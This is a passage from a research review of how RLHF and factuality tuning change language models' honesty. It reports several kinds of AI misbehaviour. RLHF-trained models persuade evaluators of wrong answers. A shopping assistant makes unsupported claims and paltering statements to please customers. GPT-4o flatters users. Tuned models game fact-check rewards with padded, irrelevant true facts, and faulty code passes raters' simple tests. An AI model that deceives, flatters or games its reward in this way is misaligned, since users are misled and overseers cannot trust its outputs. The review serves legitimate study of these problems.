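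Chandna and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these features of the setup. That is only partly right, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them. The paper doesn't mention the truncation, which is hard to defend as a way to simulate hurried raters because it withheld the evidence from both the model being trained and its judge.

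The original experiment is therefore good evidence about the unusual case in which neither the model nor the reward model has the facts, but weak evidence about RLHF in general. The evaluators' results before RLHF are still informative, because people who had the passage and were offered a bonus for accuracy accepted more than two in five wrong answers, even though the SFT model's arguments were clumsier.

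Chandna and colleagues also examined the programming experiment but did not retrain its model. The software cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is harder to check. They doubt that this explains most of the effect in that experiment.

### A shopping assistant that knows more than its customer

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated online shop to study how RLHF affects an assistant that has information the customer can't check during the conversation. Each of the 1,200 scenarios offers three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The assistant sees a table of features, which may have gaps.

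Liang and colleagues wrote three versions of the entry for the cheapest product in each scenario, in which the requested feature was present, absent or unknown. They compared Llama-3-8B with a version trained with RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model sorted the assistant's claims.

| The assistant's information | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | Claims the feature is present, after RLHF |
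|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so before RLHF, the assistant's table supported 73% of its claims to customers that the product had the feature. After RLHF, the table supported only 39% of them. In the same shop, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose above 80%.

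The assistant might have made more false claims because training had muddled its grasp of the facts. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its belief. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index, after the same idea of Harry Frankfurt's that DeVilling used:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \big|\,r(p, y)\,\big|$$

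Here $p$ is the model's belief that a statement is true, $y$ is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it tells them the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. An index near 0 means that the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. Because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, a model that consistently claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0.

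The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still had the information but that its claims depended less on that information. DeVilling's argument lacked this kind of evidence. However, the evidence depends on treating an answer to a multiple-choice question as a belief, and the GPT-4 results showed that post-training can also distort the probabilities of such answers.

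Besides outright false claims, Liang and colleagues looked for paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled, exceeding that of unsupported claims. Checking an answer claim by claim would not catch paltering, because each claim is true.

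The evidence for paltering is less reliable than the figures in the table. A language model identified the paltering, and people who labeled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The model matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but that verdict is a weak standard because the labelers barely agreed.

The shop was also an extreme setting. Training rewarded satisfaction during the conversation, before customers could find out what they had bought, and used two small models from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. On two other sets of prompts, covering many kinds of advice and political questions, misleading language increased by about 4% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. The large effects Liang and colleagues found therefore apply mainly to training that rewards pleasing people who can't check the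 answer.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy causes factual errors when the user is wrong. Suppose a user asks how Thomas Edison came to invent the telephone. A model that would name Alexander Graham Bell if asked directly who invented it might still explain how Edison did it, and a user who believes the premise may rate that answer highly. Requests for biographies rarely contain a false belief, so a model could do well on them and still be sycophantic.

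The main experiments in the 2023 sycophancy study by Sharma and colleagues used natural prompts, but Wen and colleagues point out that the part with human judges used a prompt telling the model to deceive the judges. That part therefore shows that a model can fool people when instructed to, but not that training alone makes it do so.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

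Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has led released systems to mislead people, but they treat paid annotation as a separate case. The distinction matters because users rate answers to their own questions, often about things they don't know, and may want their opinions confirmed. Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions and can receive instructions, training and time to check them. They have less reason to favor answers that agree with them, though Hosking and colleagues found that they still miss errors.

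Chatbot Arena falls between the two, since its visitors write their own questions but compare two answers side by side. Wen and colleagues note that such votes often come from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each. Results from one kind of rating may therefore not apply to another, even when papers call both "human feedback".

### Giving raters better tools

To catch factual errors, raters need time to use evidence as well as access to it. Labelers in the study by Hosking and colleagues could search the web, and readers in the study by Wen and colleagues had the passage, but both groups missed many errors.

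The students who judged programs could run them, which is a stronger check than reading them. In an earlier pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some faulty programs passed every test a student wrote. In one case, a student caught the faulty program from the SFT model, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the one from the trained model, which passed only 26.8%. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still accepted more faulty ones. Checks that cover only easy cases can therefore mislead judges once a model has been trained against similar checks.

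Raters could also get help from a language model, which could criticize an answer, break it into smaller parts or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues recommend testing such help on errors designed or trained to mislead, because most studies have used easier ones. The help can also be wrong. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 research by Si and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on a model's explanations when these were convincing but incorrect. If the model supplies a passage from a reliable source, the rater has something to check, rather than just another confident verdict to judge.

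## What happens when the preferred answer is chosen by fact-checking

When a fact check chooses the preferred answer, small models write fewer false claims, at least on the kind of question they trained on. In the best-known experiment, Llama-2 7B made 5.2 false claims per biography after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 2.0 after factuality tuning. Gains on other kinds of question are smaller, and some tuned models get worse. The tuning seems to change which facts and guesses a model writes down rather than how many facts it has, so a model with no facts about a subject can improve only by writing less.

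### How FactTune builds its preference pairs

Tian and colleagues call their method FactTune. They started with 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions, and set aside 59 people and 50 conditions for testing. A model wrote ten short biographies of each remaining person and six answers to each of six questions about each remaining condition.

GPT-3.5 then split every answer into atomic claims, which Tian and colleagues scored in two ways. The first, FActScore, checks each claim against Wikipedia. The second used no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. A program grouped matching answers, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, so 16 "cello" answers out of 20 would give a score of 0.8. The question has to be specific,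 because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might get "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would lower the score of a well-known fact to 0.5.

This confidence score measures how consistently the model answers the question, but it doesn't check whether that answer matches the original claim. A biography that called Yo-Yo Ma a flutist would lead to the same question and also score 0.8. In addition, Llama-1 7B answered the questions in every experiment, so when Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2, they used an older model's confidence.

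An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. Tian and colleagues paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and dropped ties. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs, and the medical questions yielded up to 13,500. They fine-tuned the model on all the answers and then ran DPO on the pairs. The finished model answers without a fact-checker or search tool.

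### Fewer errors, and sometimes more facts

| Llama-2 7B, claims per answer | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| SFT, then Wikipedia-scored tuning | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| SFT, then confidence-scored tuning | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Chat (Meta's RLHF model) | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
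| Chat, then Wikipedia-scored tuning | 19.94 | 4.06 | 9.38 | 5.25 |
| Chat, then confidence-scored tuning | 20.91 | 4.84 | 10.34 | 5.69 |

Tuning on answers scored against Wikipedia raised the SFT model's precision from 70.1% to 89.5% on biographies and from 63.5% to 78.3% on medical questions, both by adding correct claims and by removing false ones. Tuning on answers scored by confidence removed about as many false claims from the biographies but added no correct ones. It was less reliable on medical questions, where Llama-1's false claims rose slightly, from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer.

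The gains were smaller when training started from Llama-2-Chat instead of the SFT model. Tuning on answers scored against Wikipedia cut false claims in biographies by 37%, compared with 61% for the SFT model, and in medical answers by only 5%, compared with 49%. According to the paper, Llama-1 7B generated the answers in the training set. If Tian and colleagues used the same answers for the chat model, it was trained on another model's mistakes, which may explain part of the difference. Most assistants have already gone through general preference tuning, so the chat results are probably the better guide to what FactTune would do for them.

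Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so the model might have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To test this, they paid people to count the facts and errors in Llama-1's answers. Crowd workers miss many errors when they rate answers, but these workers were given the relevant Wikipedia article and asked only to count. By their count, accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as FActScore measured. On medical questions, it rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 by FActScore. The improvement is therefore real, but FActScore may overstate it on medical questions.

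Tuning also changed the models' writing style. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-tuned model less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Some tuned biographies also lost their chronological order. For example, the SFT model's biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani begins with his birth, followed by his education and career. The tuned model's version begins with his company and fortune, followed by his birth and where he lives now. FActScore gives no credit for order, so training did not reward preserving it.

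The remaining errors can sound as certain as the facts. The tuned Llama-1 wrote that Greta Gerwig was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but didn't act in. This fits DeVilling's argument, but it is only one example, and Tian and colleagues didn't measure how confident the wording was.

### Why unfamiliar examples teach a model to guess

Schulman argued that training a model on facts it never learned teaches it to make things up. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama-2 7B. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. Their idea is that fine-tuning can't easily teach the model the answer to each unfamiliar question, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. They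 describe the result as an intelligent "blind guess":

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ is a set of probabilities over possible answers that is the same for every question, and $P_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the $P$ with the lowest total loss.

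Kang and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions by arranging the training data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model still favored the right letter on new questions about familiar material. As questions became less familiar, it moved toward an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

They then trained models on trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model learned to abstain on those questions and answer the others. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned at random, the model learned to abstain about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

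With a suitable reward, a model can learn when to abstain without anyone having to find and relabel the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, guessing could never do worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had the higher expected score only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right, the same threshold as in Goldberg's example. The model trained with this reward learned to abstain. This supports Schulman's case for reinforcement learning, provided wrong answers can be reliably detected.

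The blind guess would also explain why Lin and colleagues' model invented more after training on biographies written with a search tool.

### When the reward model guesses too

A reward model that predicts factuality without looking anything up has the same problem. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a score that adds 2 points for each claim in an answer that FActScore judged true and subtracts 3 for each it judged false. For a claim it can't judge, such a model tends to predict whatever reward unfamiliar claims usually received in its training data.

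Kang and colleagues compared reward models trained on two sources of data. The standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which has learned more facts than Llama-2 7B. Many claims unfamiliar to the reward model were therefore true and had high scores, so it learned to overrate unfamiliar details. The "conservative" reward model was trained on Llama-2 7B's own answers, in which unfamiliar details were mostly wrong. The researchers then used each reward model to train Llama-2 7B with PPO.

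| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO models made about the same number of true claims, so the difference came from false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model described a yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth. Overrating a false claim teaches a model to make more claims like it, while underrating a true claim may teach the model to leave it out.

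Familiarity may not explain the whole gap. The conservative reward model also trained on the kind of text it would later score, while GPT-3.5's answers differ from Llama's in style as well as knowledge. Training a reward model on GPT-3.5 answers that contain only facts familiar to Llama would help separate the two explanations.

### Correcting ordinary preference data

FactTune generates new answers to compare. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects an existing collection of general preferences. Its method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated, then swaps the two answers if the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. The researchers also used a language model to add errors to correct answers, which created more pairs that differed in factuality.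 In 20,000 of the final 45,000 pairs, only the preferred answer was factual.

F-DPO also changes the DPO loss to put more weight on those 20,000 pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is how much more strongly the tuned model favors the winner over the loser than the reference model does, in log probabilities. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the winner is factual and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra weight. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less influence as $m$ grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its influence is below 1% of the maximum when $m$ is 50. If $\Delta h$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 100, the value used in the main experiments, its influence would still be above 99% at that margin.

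GPT-4o mini graded the trained models' answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, and Chaduvula and colleagues counted a score below 5 as a hallucination.

| Hallucination rate | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
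| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The two middle columns differ only in the choice of winner, so comparing them comes close to a direct test of whether the chooser decides the result. Swapping the misordered pairs lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, by two to six percentage points. That supports the view that the chooser matters, but for most models the extra weight on factual differences had a larger effect. Chaduvula and colleagues also tested two smaller models, without the swap-only comparison. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. One of those five, Gemma-2-2B, also had a higher rate after F-DPO than before training (11.6% against 9.8%).

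The size of these gains is uncertain because GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and graded the results. Its grades correlated with human grades at 0.8 on a sample, but it gave high factuality scores for refusing harmful requests. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the model trained with ordinary DPO complied and scored 1, while the F-DPO model objected and scored 9. Some of the measured drop in hallucinations may therefore come from the model refusing more often.

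The improvement nearly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, which had the largest gain on the main test, rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO. Rates were already low, so there was little room to improve. On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, but that result is weak evidence about long answers.

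### Checking fresh answers during training

Two newer methods fact-check the answers the model writes during training and use the results directly as rewards, instead of first turning them into preference pairs as DPO requires.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) proposed Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH) in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. The model answers a question, splits its answer into statements and compares each one with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It labels each statement correct, wrong or too vague to settle, with separate labels for hedged statements, and rates how informative the statement is from 1 to 5. The reward for each statement goes to the word in the answer where that statement ends. Training can therefore penalize one false claim in an otherwise accurate answer, which a single preference label can't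 do.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA raised the precision of its answers from 63.9% to 68.6%, averaged across HotpotQA, SQuAD and biographies. Precision reached only 64.7% when the same feedback was combined into a single reward for the whole answer, so most of the gain depended on locating the errors. Letting the model judge itself mattered less, since precision still reached 67.5% when the judge was an unchanging copy of the original model.

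A DPO baseline modeled on FactTune raised the average on the same Llama model by less than a point, to 64.5%. Like Tian and colleagues' results with Llama-2-Chat, this suggests that FactTune helps a model less if it has already gone through preference tuning. RLFH also made Qwen2.5-7B answer fewer of the biography prompts, 59% compared with 73% before training. If the model skipped the people it would have been least accurate about, its precision would rise even if its other biographies were no better.

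Li and colleagues, at Baidu, took a different approach in KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework). It rewards answers for covering their checklists of supported facts, which come from the pretrained model's own answers. During training, a program counts the checklist facts that a new answer states correctly ($C$), contradicts ($X$) or leaves out ($M$). The factual part of the reward, with the weights that worked best when training began from the pretrained model, is

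$$R = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{C}{C+X+M} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{C}{C+X} + \frac{1}{2}\,T$$

where $T$ is the average score from a small model that estimates whether each claim in the answer is true. Suppose an answer states 12 facts from a checklist of 20, contradicts 3 and leaves out 5. The first two fractions are 0.6 and 0.8. If $T$ is 0.7, the reward is 0.70. Smaller terms cover format, length and general human preference.

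Li and colleagues also trained the same SFT version of Qwen2.5-14B with several other combinations of algorithm and reward:

| Qwen2.5-14B | Precision on biographies | Precision on LongFact | F1@64 on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.7% | 76.0% | 0.507 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by FActScore | 53.0% | 76.5% | 0.512 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by KLCF's rewards | 54.9% | 77.9% | 0.530 |
| GRPO, FActScore as reward | 57.6% | 78.0% | 0.504 |
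| GRPO, FActScore and number of claims as reward | 53.9% | 75.7% | 0.685 |
| KLCF (GRPO with KLCF's rewards) | 55.7% | 78.3% | 0.692 |

Changing how the preferred answer was chosen made little difference with DPO, but with online training it changed how much the model wrote. Using FActScore alone as the reward gave the highest precision on biographies but did not improve F1@64, which also counts detail. Adding the number of claims to that reward brought F1@64 close to KLCF's, so most of KLCF's advantage over plain FActScore on this measure probably comes from rewarding detail. KLCF was somewhat more precise than the combined reward, and its reward takes about a fifth as long to compute as FActScore and requires no searches during training.

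### Outside the training domain

Most of these models were tested on tasks similar to their training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two chat models only on biographies of famous people, using FActScore to choose the preferred answers, but also tested them on other tasks. FAVA asks for long answers on many topics. The false-premise questions, such as why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his prize was for 1921), contain a mistake that the model should point out. The short questions ask for a single fact.

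| Before → after DPO | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
| FAVA, precision | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| False-premise questions, accuracy | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → 56.0% |
| Short questions, accuracy | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |

Precision on the other long answers rose by two or three points, about half the gain on biographies. The tests included only 44 biographies and 100 FAVA requests, so differences this small could be partly due to chance. Both models did worse on short questions. On false-premise questions, Llama-2's score rose while Llama-3's fell by 27 points. Four other preference-tuning algorithms also gave mixed results, and adding more biography pairs made Llama-2's short answers worse.

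Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that the training barely affected the model outside biographies. They compared Llama-2's word choices before and after tuning and found nearly three times as many changes in biographies as in FAVA answers. This fits the small gains on FAVA, but it can't explain Llama-3's 27-point loss on false premises, because a loss that large means the training changed the model a great deal.

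Their remedy was to add preference pairs about single facts. They asked the model whether a claim was true, kept the claims on which it gave conflicting answers, and marked the correct answer as preferred. With DPO, this improved Llama-2 on all four tests. Llama-3 improved on questions with false premises and on short questions but became less precise on both kinds of long answer. Its average over the four tests was still lower than before any tuning (76.2% against 78.2%).

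RLFH transferred better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained only on HotpotQA questions, but its precision on biographies still rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, while the share of prompts it answered fell from 84% to 79%. HotpotQA's wide range of subjects may help more than thousands of pairs about celebrities. But RLFH also checks newly generated answers and rewards individual statements, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

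### Whether the model learns new facts

The clearest evidence that tuning can reduce errors without adding knowledge comes from the version of FactTune that scores claims by a model's confidence. Its training used no information about which claims were true, yet Llama-2's false claims per biography fell from 5.19 to 2.06. Llama-2 could only have learned to avoid the kinds of claim on which an earlier Llama model gave inconsistent answers.

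The results of tuning on answers scored against Wikipedia are harder to interpret because the model also stated about five more correct facts per biography. The training data contained only answers that a language model had written from memory, not the Wikipedia articles, and the test biographies were about people who weren't in the training set. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned the extra facts during tuning.

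Tian and colleagues' comparison with inference-time intervention (ITI) supports the same conclusion. ITI shifts a model's internal activity, as it writes, in a direction associated with true statements, without changing the model's weights. Applied to the Llama-2 SFT model, it raised correct claims from 12.19 to 18.50 per biography, so the model evidently had many facts that it wasn't stating. That increase was larger than FactTune's, but ITI still left 5.75 false claims per biography.

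A fact check could still teach a model something about the subjects it trains on. Suppose a model gives the year of birth as 1955 in seven of ten biographies it writes of a person, and as 1957 in the other three. If Wikipedia supports 1957, the check favors those three, and training could make 1957 the model's usual answer. Tests that ask about other people wouldn't detect this.

Li and colleagues designed KLCF to make a model state what it has already learned, and they say that adding new facts would require retrieval or data from people. They also warn that treating the pretrained model's knowledge as the boundary could reinforce its mistakes, so they use Wikipedia to verify the checklists and train the truth-scoring model.

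## Whether factual gains are paid for with shorter, less relevant or withheld answers

Factuality tuning can, but need not, make answers shorter or fill them with irrelevant facts. When Chen and colleagues, at Meta, rewarded only factual precision, their model made more true claims, yet a GPT-4o judge usually preferred the original model's answers. Adding a reward for relevance reversed that preference and lowered precision by less than two points. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" also makes it withhold some answers that would have been right, and this problem is harder to fix.

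### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

An answer with ten true claims and no false ones has a precision of 100%. An eleventh claim can't raise that score, and would lower it if false. In general, an extra claim raises precision on average only if its chance of being true is higher than the answer's current precision. Training a model on precision alone therefore favors answers that stop after a few safe facts.

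Rewarding the number of true claims encourages longer answers, but not ones that stay on the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. If the answer made one claim about Wildes and 30 about the law, all supported, it would get a perfect score for both precision and F1@20. An answer with eight true claims about Wildes and two false ones would give the user far more information about him but score lower on both.

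Chen and colleagues therefore added a term for relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats reference}]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 instead.

The first fraction is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The added 1 also penalizes very short answers. On this fraction, an error-free answer scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.83 with five and 0.95 with twenty. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before, so a sixth adds about three times as much as a twenty-first.

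For the relevance term, the original model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether the new answer is better. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the new answer is judged better and 0 otherwise.

The two answers used earlier to illustrate F1@K show how the weights change the result. The short answer makes five claims, all supported. The long one makes 20 supported claims and five unsupported ones. Suppose only the long answer beats the reference.

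| Weights | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only ($\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0$) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Small weight on detail ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0$) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Large weight on detail ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0$) | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Relevance, no detail ($\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Relevance and detail ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 1.01 | 1.17 |

The short answer wins on precision. Without the relevance term, the long answer overtakes it once $\lambda$ is above about 0.05.

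A relevance weight of 0.1 can offset a precision gap of only about ten points, so a padded answer can still score higher than a relevant one. In the Leon Wildes example, with $\lambda$ at 0, the answer full of immigration law would score 0.97, while the answer mostly about Wildes would score 0.83 even with the relevance bonus. The relevance term works best when the competing answers are similarly accurate.

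### What the reward achieved

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. They first used SFT on the most precise of ten answers the model generated for each prompt, then applied either DPO or GRPO. The results below are averages over six sets of requests for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

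| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% (itself) |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO with precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| ... with precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| ... with precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
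| ... with all three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| ... with all three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Their main model is the one with precision and relevance and no detail term. Compared with the original, its hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points, it made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o liked its answers slightly better. (The original model's results on the six sets average 24.1 supported claims, not 23.5, which would make the increase about 20%.)

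Answers gained detail mainly on the hard questions from FACTORY, where the number of supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2. It hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA. The FACTORY questions were also the only set on which GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers, though by a small margin.

Choosing the most precise answers for SFT reduced detail by about a quarter. GRPO with precision as the only reward then raised detail well above the original level, contrary to what the arithmetic suggests, while the win rate fell. The added 1 in the denominator may have discouraged very short answers, but Chen and colleagues also found that some of the extra facts had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail as well made this padding worse and raised precision further, because general statements are plentiful and easy to get right. The model with the lowest win rate in the table has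 the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims.

DPO matched the main model's precision, but its win rate was 16.6 points lower. Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, so it is fairer to compare DPO with the GRPO model rewarded only for precision. That model's win rate was 5.7 points higher than DPO's, and adding the relevance term accounts for the other 10.9 points. Better pairs might also have helped DPO, since Lin and colleagues preserved their model's instruction-following under DPO by discarding pairs whose answers differed too much in instruction-following.

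The improvement in precision is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to compute the reward and to measure the final results. They checked claims with Llama-3.3-70B during training and with VeriScore's original small models afterwards, but both versions look for the same kinds of claim and check them using Google. A model that learned to write claims that are easy to confirm by searching would score well on both. Chen and colleagues say they did not have people check the answers because it would cost about $4 per answer.

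### Giving no credit to an answer with any error

A different team from the one at Meta avoided counting claims in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 point if a checker finds no conflict between it and a set of retrieved web passages, and 0 otherwise, whether the answer has one error or twenty.

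This should favor short answers even more strongly than precision does, because each extra claim can only reduce the chance of a reward. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims has a 74% chance of earning the point, and one with thirty has a 40% chance. The KL penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the trained model from giving one-line answers. In one comparison, when Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The right value seems to depend on the model, because their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001.

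The results for Qwen3-8B compare four kinds of training. The two middle columns give the share of claims unsupported by evidence in two sets of long answers, biographies and WildHallucination. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed competitor.

| Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval |
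|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality rating as reward | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore as reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR shortened the biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but almost all the claims it removed were unsupported. Unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct ones fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6.

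Using VeriScore as the reward reduced unsupported claims on WildHallucination about as well as Binary RAR did, but the trained model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model had learned to write general, obviously true statements and to add correct facts that nobody had asked for. The Meta team saw the same behavior before adding a relevance term to its reward. The VeriScore reward appears to have had no such term, so the comparison shows that Binary RAR is better than VeriScore alone, but not that it is better than the Meta team's full reward. With Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score fell by only 3.3 points.

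A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't by itself prevent padding. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 50% precision, answer quality still suffered. They conclude that judging the answer as a whole matters too.

Training on general quality ratings, by contrast, slightly raised the share of unsupported claims. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A relevance term can keep an answer on topic, but a fact check is still needed.

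Binary RAR has a flaw too, because it passes any claim that the retrieved passages don't mention. In the VeriScore study, search results seldom contradicted a claim, even when they didn't support it. Binary RAR uses longer passages, so its checker probably finds more contradictions, but an invented detail about an obscure person could still pass.

### Who loses when a model says "I don't know"

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on short questions and told it to say "I don't know" when unsure. After training with Binary RAR, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, which asks for single facts, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA.

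The paper's figures imply that the share of correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. For each correct answer lost, training removed about 18 wrong ones on PopQA but only about five on GPQA.

If 100 people each asked a PopQA question, abstention would spare about 44 of them a wrong answer, while two or three would lose a correct one and get nothing in return. How much a lost answer matters also depends on what the person planned to do with it. Abstention best protects people who would have acted on the answer at once, but it takes a useful lead from those who planned to check it.

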